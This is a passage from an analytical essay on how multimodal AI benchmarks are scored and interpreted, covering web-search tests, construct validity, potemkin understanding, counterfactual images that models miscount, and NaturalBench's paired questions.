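More than a third of its correct answers therefore came without the picture that was supposed to supply them, probably from memory, guessing or another picture of the same thing. The first-level questions are even easier to answer this way. They are about a visual detail, such as a colour or a count, of something the model has to identify and look up. Gemini answered 41.3% of them correctly without any search or picture, and only 46.1% with tools.

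The same split gives a rough measure of perception. Gemini found the right image but still answered wrongly on about 40% of the first-level questions and about a quarter of the second-level ones. Some of these errors must be misreadings of the picture, though the model may also have picked the wrong one of the five results. Wu and colleagues tested perception more directly by changing what an agent sees during its search. All their agents saw the pictures that came with the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 12.3% with text search alone, 19.1% when another call to the same model described the pictures that the search found, and 22.5% when the agent could look at them and crop them. With descriptions, it missed 20 questions that it had answered correctly by looking, but got 13 right that it had missed by looking. Written descriptions can therefore help an agent keep track of many pictures,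 even though they leave out details.

Image search accounts for less of the gain from tools than the tests' purpose would suggest. On the open-web level of InterLV-Search, where images are meant to guide the search, GPT-5.4 scored 20.0% without tools, 36.1% with every tool except image search and 44.3% with all of them. Two thirds of the gain therefore remained without image search. Hou and colleagues suggest that the web has enough text to make up for much of the missing visual evidence. On VisBrowse-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues designed so that the visual evidence would be irreplaceable, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.6% with text search and 47.6% with all five tools. Kimi K2.5, which used image search more often than most models, benefited more from the visual tools. It gained almost nothing from text search, but its score rose from 21.9% to 41.4% when the visual tools were added.

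Process scores measure how much of a task an agent completed, but not how it did so. On BrowseComp-V3, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 40.8% of the sub-goals without any tools, so a remembered fact earns the same credit as one found by searching. In VisSearch-Bench, too, a judge bases the process score on the agent's final answer, not its searches. Entity recall, which Zeng and colleagues used on VDR-Bench, is based on the searches, but it gives no credit for something the model recognised correctly without searching.

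The difference between a process score and a final score is an unreliable measure of how well a model combines evidence, because all-or-nothing scoring can produce a large difference by itself, as on FCMR. Gemini 3 Pro achieved 62.4% of the sub-goals on BrowseComp-V3 but answered only 22.9% of the questions. *BrowseComp-V3* attributes such gaps to models losing consistency over long tasks, but a model that achieved each of three sub-goals independently 62.4% of the time would achieve all three only 24% of the time. The same applies to VisSearch-Bench's catalogue tasks, where GPT-5.5 had a process score of 44.1% and an accuracy of 8.8%.

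Two benchmarks give more direct evidence about combining. BrowseComp-V3 sorts its questions by whether they concern one region of a picture, several regions or several pictures. GPT-5.2's process score was 61.8% for one region, 55.3% for several regions and 57.9% for several pictures, so comparing separate pictures was no harder for it than comparing parts of one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.0% on the open-web questions of InterLV-Search when the search was a single chain and 37.9% when it had to compare several candidates before going on. Comparing candidates requires more searches as well as more combining, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

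People scored 68.0% on BrowseComp-V3, with up to 30 minutes per question, and their process score was 82.9%. They struggled most with getting through large amounts of text, while models struggled most with integrating text and images. People's accuracy also fell faster than models' as the search path got longer, perhaps because models can fill some gaps from memory.

To measure how well a model combines evidence, separately from how well it searches, researchers would have to give the model all the evidence it needs and score only the answer, as Cai and colleagues did with CrossModalQA. The main comparisons in these web tests don't include such a run, although several of the tests already have the records needed for one. HyperBrowseComp, for instance, gives the exact location of the evidence for each question, such as a page number, a position on a map or a time in a video.

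## From a good score to an understanding of the world

A web benchmark usually scores only the final answer, but people conclude more from the score, such as that the model understands pictures or the world they show. That conclusion rests on four claims. The train question, with the platform in a photo and the departure times in a table, shows how each claim can be false even when the ones before it are true.

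| Claim | How it can fail | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The answer key lists the wrong time | A second person checks the key |
| The model used each source | It said 9:15 because most trains in the test leave then | The score falls when either source is missing |
| The model joined the sources | It read the time from whichever source happened to show it | It answers questions that neither source can settle alone |
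| The model has a picture of the world that would serve in new cases | It matches platform numbers to rows, and still says 9:15 when a sign in the photo announces a cancellation | It answers correctly after changes that its training didn't cover |

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, should be 41% sure of all four. Evidence for separate claims may also fail to connect, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out. A developer's score on questions about supplied text and a firm's study of memos that staff review can both be sound without either supporting the other. Similarly, OMHBench shows that Gemini 3 Flash can combine information from a chart, a report and a conversation. If another test showed that it looks closely at photos, the two results together would still not show whether it can combine information from a photo and a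 recording.

### Three views of understanding

On a behavioural view, a system understands something if it answers correctly and consistently however the conditions change, because we have no better evidence that other people understand. Turing's proposal rests on this idea, and the visual Turing tests of 2014 and 2015 applied it to pictures. On this view a high score is not enough, because the system must also answer correctly when the question is reworded, the image is changed or the sources are reordered.

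*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) similarly defends language models against the charge that they repeat patterns of words without grasping their meaning. It uses tasks in constructed languages and argues that the results show models forming abstractions through meaning. But the tasks were hard even for models that score well on established benchmarks. The paper concludes that comparing a model's output with answer keys or with human performance is not enough.

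A second view is that understanding requires grounding, a link between words and the things they refer to. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people using it. The octopus can keep up small talk, but it cannot help when the other person asks how to use some sticks to fend off an angry bear.

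Multimodal models train on images as well as text, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly, but sceptics can still say that a model ignores the link that images provide. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues this in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, citing Asadi and colleagues' experiments without images. He relies most on the text-only model that ranked first on a chest X-ray test. He infers that jobs which need visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques, and that home robots without such understanding would be mere demonstrations.

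The X-ray result is evidence about the test, not about what a multimodal model does when given an X-ray, so it doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Whether a model can read a building plan or find its way around a kitchen is a separate question that needs tests with plans and kitchens.

On the third view, which concerns scores more than minds, a score supports only the interpretations that someone has given evidence for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this account of validity from educational testing and asks researchers to define the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow, and show how far those conditions hold. The most modest conclusion is that a model will do about as well on new questions from the same source, while the conclusion that it understands images is much stronger.

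Ability is harder to measure than length because no instrument measures it directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) uses the established term construct validity for whether a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks to argue that evidence of construct validity is often missing, and calls many benchmarks largely useless as a result. That goes too far for tests with text-only baselines and removal experiments, which provide some of this evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used test set-ups for agents and found no usable estimate of how valid their grading is, so a score of 82% on one of them doesn't show that an agent has 82% of the intended ability.

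### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why an exam can work for people and fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the mistake. The researchers call the smallest such set of questions a keystone. Let f* be the correct rule for sorting examples of a concept from non-examples, and f the rule that a person actually follows. Then, for people,

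if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question about a concept correctly but still gets other questions about it wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, used a word that didn't rhyme when it wrote in that scheme, and then recognised the mistake.

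Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of further questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.40 for writing new examples, 0.40 for editing examples and 0.55 for recognising them. The last figure is double the models' actual error rate of 27.5%, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1.

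A definition may be too weak a test of understanding, since a student can recite a formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications, and found only modest gains on later questions. Their comparison with people is less secure, because they give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but no human scores on the same tasks. Some of the psychology items came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a person could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel.

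All these concepts were textual, but the same argument applies to pictures. If a child correctly counts the legs of a dog in a photo, that is good evidence that the child can count legs. The same answer from a model is very weak evidence, because a model can learn in training that dogs have four legs and then answer without counting.

### Images that contradict common knowledge

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) separated counting from recall by changing one feature of familiar things. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a fifth leg to a puma or an extra row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their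 answers would have been right for the normal version.

The average includes optical illusions, where the questions have yes-or-no answers and the models scored 50.9%, about what guessing would give. Across the other six subjects the average was only 11.4%, and for animals' legs it was 2.1%. Some of the images are hard for people too. A logo on a car can be tiny, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because when Vo and colleagues asked directly whether an animal had four legs, or the equivalent for other subjects, the models got only 25.1% right on altered images, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

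Two tests from 2026 repeated the experiment with other models. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, paired ordinary and altered images in five areas, from missing body parts to brain scans in which the tumour region came from a different type of scan. Their main prompts remind the model of the usual fact before asking about the image, so the scores also reflect how easily a suggestion sways a model. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, used small, clearly visible counts in 554 pairs of images, and checked each pair by hand. These are the three tests' results, in per cent:

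| Test | Who answered | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias (Vo and colleagues) | Five models, average | 100 | 17.1 |
| PriVE-Bench (Sun, Tu and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| PriVE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| CounterCount | 16 models, average | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The task was clearly easy for people, although the human figures for CounterCount slightly overstate how well one person would do, because each answer is the majority vote of 25 people who saw the image for a few seconds.

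In CounterCount, 77% of the models' errors on altered images were the usual count, compared with the third expected if the models had guessed at random among the three wrong options. The models gave the usual count in 39.1% of all answers on altered images and the true count in 49.5%. Together these make 88.6%, close to the models' 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images, where the usual count is the true one. This suggests that roughly four in ten of the correct answers on ordinary images could have come from recall, although a model may look more carefully at one kind of image than the other.

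Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary images but did worse on altered ones than Gemma-4-31B, an open model, which got 64.6%. The models gave the usual count more often when something was missing, as with a three-legged dog (64% to 67% of answers), than when something was extra, as with a three-tailed cat (22% to 36%).

These numbers don't describe the best systems of late 2026. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main comparison. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points on average, but the researchers didn't try this with the two closed models. In other image tests, reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many of the tasks, while Google's Gemini models did not.

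The models in the table did badly by the behavioural standard, because their answers stayed the same when the facts changed. The results also show why researchers should state how they interpret a score. A perfect score on ordinary images is good evidence that a model knows how many legs a puma has, but almost no evidence that it can count the legs in a picture.

### Did the models see the change?

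A model might fail on an altered image because it doesn't detect the change, or because it does but gives more weight to what is usual. Several results favour the second explanation. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, the parts of a model that process the picture, and it counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the parrot in the picture seems to be enough to trigger the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

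Alzahrani and colleagues also made 14 open models give more internal weight, or attention, to the region with the altered feature. This raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model. They conclude that the evidence is partly available but underused. The gain is small next to the 42-point gap in accuracy between ordinary and altered images, so attention alone doesn't explain most of the failure.

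*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) approaches the question by sampling several answers from three models. Its measure, prior-lock, is the chance that all of k sampled answers follow the usual expectation:

prior-lock@k = average over questions of C(p, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers sampled for a question, p is how many of them follow the expectation, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If six of eight answers follow the expectation, the chance that two drawn from the eight both do is 15/28, or 54%. Going from one answer to eight lowered prior-lock by 14 to 18 points and raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 points. The paper presents this as proof that the visual evidence is accessible but suppressed. However, a model that couldn't see the change and varied its guesses would also be more likely to give at least one correct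 answer in eight tries than in one, so the classifier's result is better evidence.

If the image encoder does register the fifth leg, these models have the link between words and pictures that the grounding argument is about, but often give it too little weight. Giving them a better view doesn't reliably fix this. In PriVE-Bench, crops and enlarged views of the altered region helped the closed models but had weak or negative effects on several open ones.

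Training can make models rely more on what they see, though so far only narrowly. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. Their accuracy on the altered animals in VLMBias rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but gains on its other subjects were smaller and less consistent. A model that had learned to count what it sees should have improved on stripes and stars too. Like the CLEVR models that learned that cubes are not red, these models seem to have learned something about the objects they trained on instead of learning to rely on the image in general.

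### Paired questions about ordinary photos

A model could fail on five-legged pumas yet read ordinary photos well. *NaturalBench* (2024) tests models on ordinary photos while still penalizing those that answer without looking. As Goyal and colleagues did for VQA v2, it pairs photos that have different answers to the same question. It then adds a second question whose answers also differ between the photos, so each item has four combinations of photo and question. A model that gives the same answer for both photos, or for both questions, must get some of the four wrong.

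The researchers looked for pairs of similar photos whose captions CLIP and another matching model had mixed up. ChatGPT read the two captions and wrote the questions, and two people had to agree on each answer. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 on half the questions without the images. It did no better than chance on the other half, though the same procedure beat chance on six older benchmarks.

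The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, on the 7,600 English question-photo combinations. The last column is each model's accuracy to the fourth power, which is how often it would get all four combinations right if its errors were independent.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Both photos right for a question | All four right | All four right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
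| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

NaturalBench emphasises the 37-point gap between o3 and people in the fourth column. That gap follows almost entirely from the 11-point gap in accuracy, because a model must give four correct answers to earn a point in that column. The column is more informative about LLaVA-1.5, which scored much lower than it would have if its errors were independent, mostly because it tended to give the same answer whatever the photo showed.

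Models often favoured "yes" or option B even when they could distinguish the photos. When the researchers adjusted the threshold for choosing an answer so that each model had to give two answers of each kind within an item, the share of items on which GPT-4o got all four answers right rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment relies on knowing that the answers alternate, information a model wouldn't have in ordinary use, but it shows that GPT-4o usually assigned an answer a higher probability when shown the photo for which that answer was correct.

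A good score on NaturalBench is good evidence that a model uses both the picture and the question. It doesn't show that the model can join facts from separate sources, since most questions specify what to look for. The test may also be unusually hard for open models that use a version of CLIP as their image encoder, because CLIP's mistakes determined which photos were included. The newest models in its table date from 2025, so current ones probably score higher.

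### When a guess counts as knowledge

A person who sees a black-and-white photo of a banana will say that the banana is yellow, and will usually be right. A model that relies on what is usual is also using knowledge about the world, so it is not necessarily at fault. Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP to break the language prior, but they hoped models would still use such knowledge, looking at the image first and falling back on facts such as the sky being blue when unsure what the image shows.

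The reply that the test is at fault is strongest when a model answers correctly without an image. If a model names the capital of Wyoming without seeing the map, it knows the capital, but the question is a poor test of map reading. To find a fault in the model, researchers have to give it an image and check whether its answer follows what the image shows.

The usual answer can be reasonable even when the model has an image. Suppose a model mistakes a four-legged dog for a five-legged one, or the reverse, 5% of the time, matching the classifier's 95% accuracy. If one dog photo in a million shows five legs, a million photos will produce about 50,000 false detections of a fifth leg and one true one. It therefore makes sense to answer "four" even when the model detects five legs.

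With the same error rate, the usual answer is the better bet only while fewer than one image in twenty is altered. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. A model that properly weighed its expectations against the chance of misreading the image should have changed its answers far more often after that warning. The reply therefore explains why a model might start from the usual count, but not why it keeps giving that count after the warning.

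The source of the expectation also matters. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) separates biases in the world, such as fire hydrants usually being red, from patterns that arise when people write the answers for a test. Knowing the usual color of hydrants is useful on any street, while answering "yes" to questions about clocks is useful only on the first VQA dataset.

The wording of a question can determine which answer is right. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. The researchers kept the cases in which a model answered both questions correctly. In these cases, the model knows the usual colour and can set that knowledge aside, as people do when they look at a strange picture. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025)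 creates a similar contrast by pairing questions that a reader could answer confidently from the text alone with unusual images that make a different answer correct.

The reply fails when the question is meant to find out whether this case is an exception. A doctor orders an X-ray to check whether a patient differs from what the doctor would otherwise expect, and for a patient who does, the usual answer may be dangerous.
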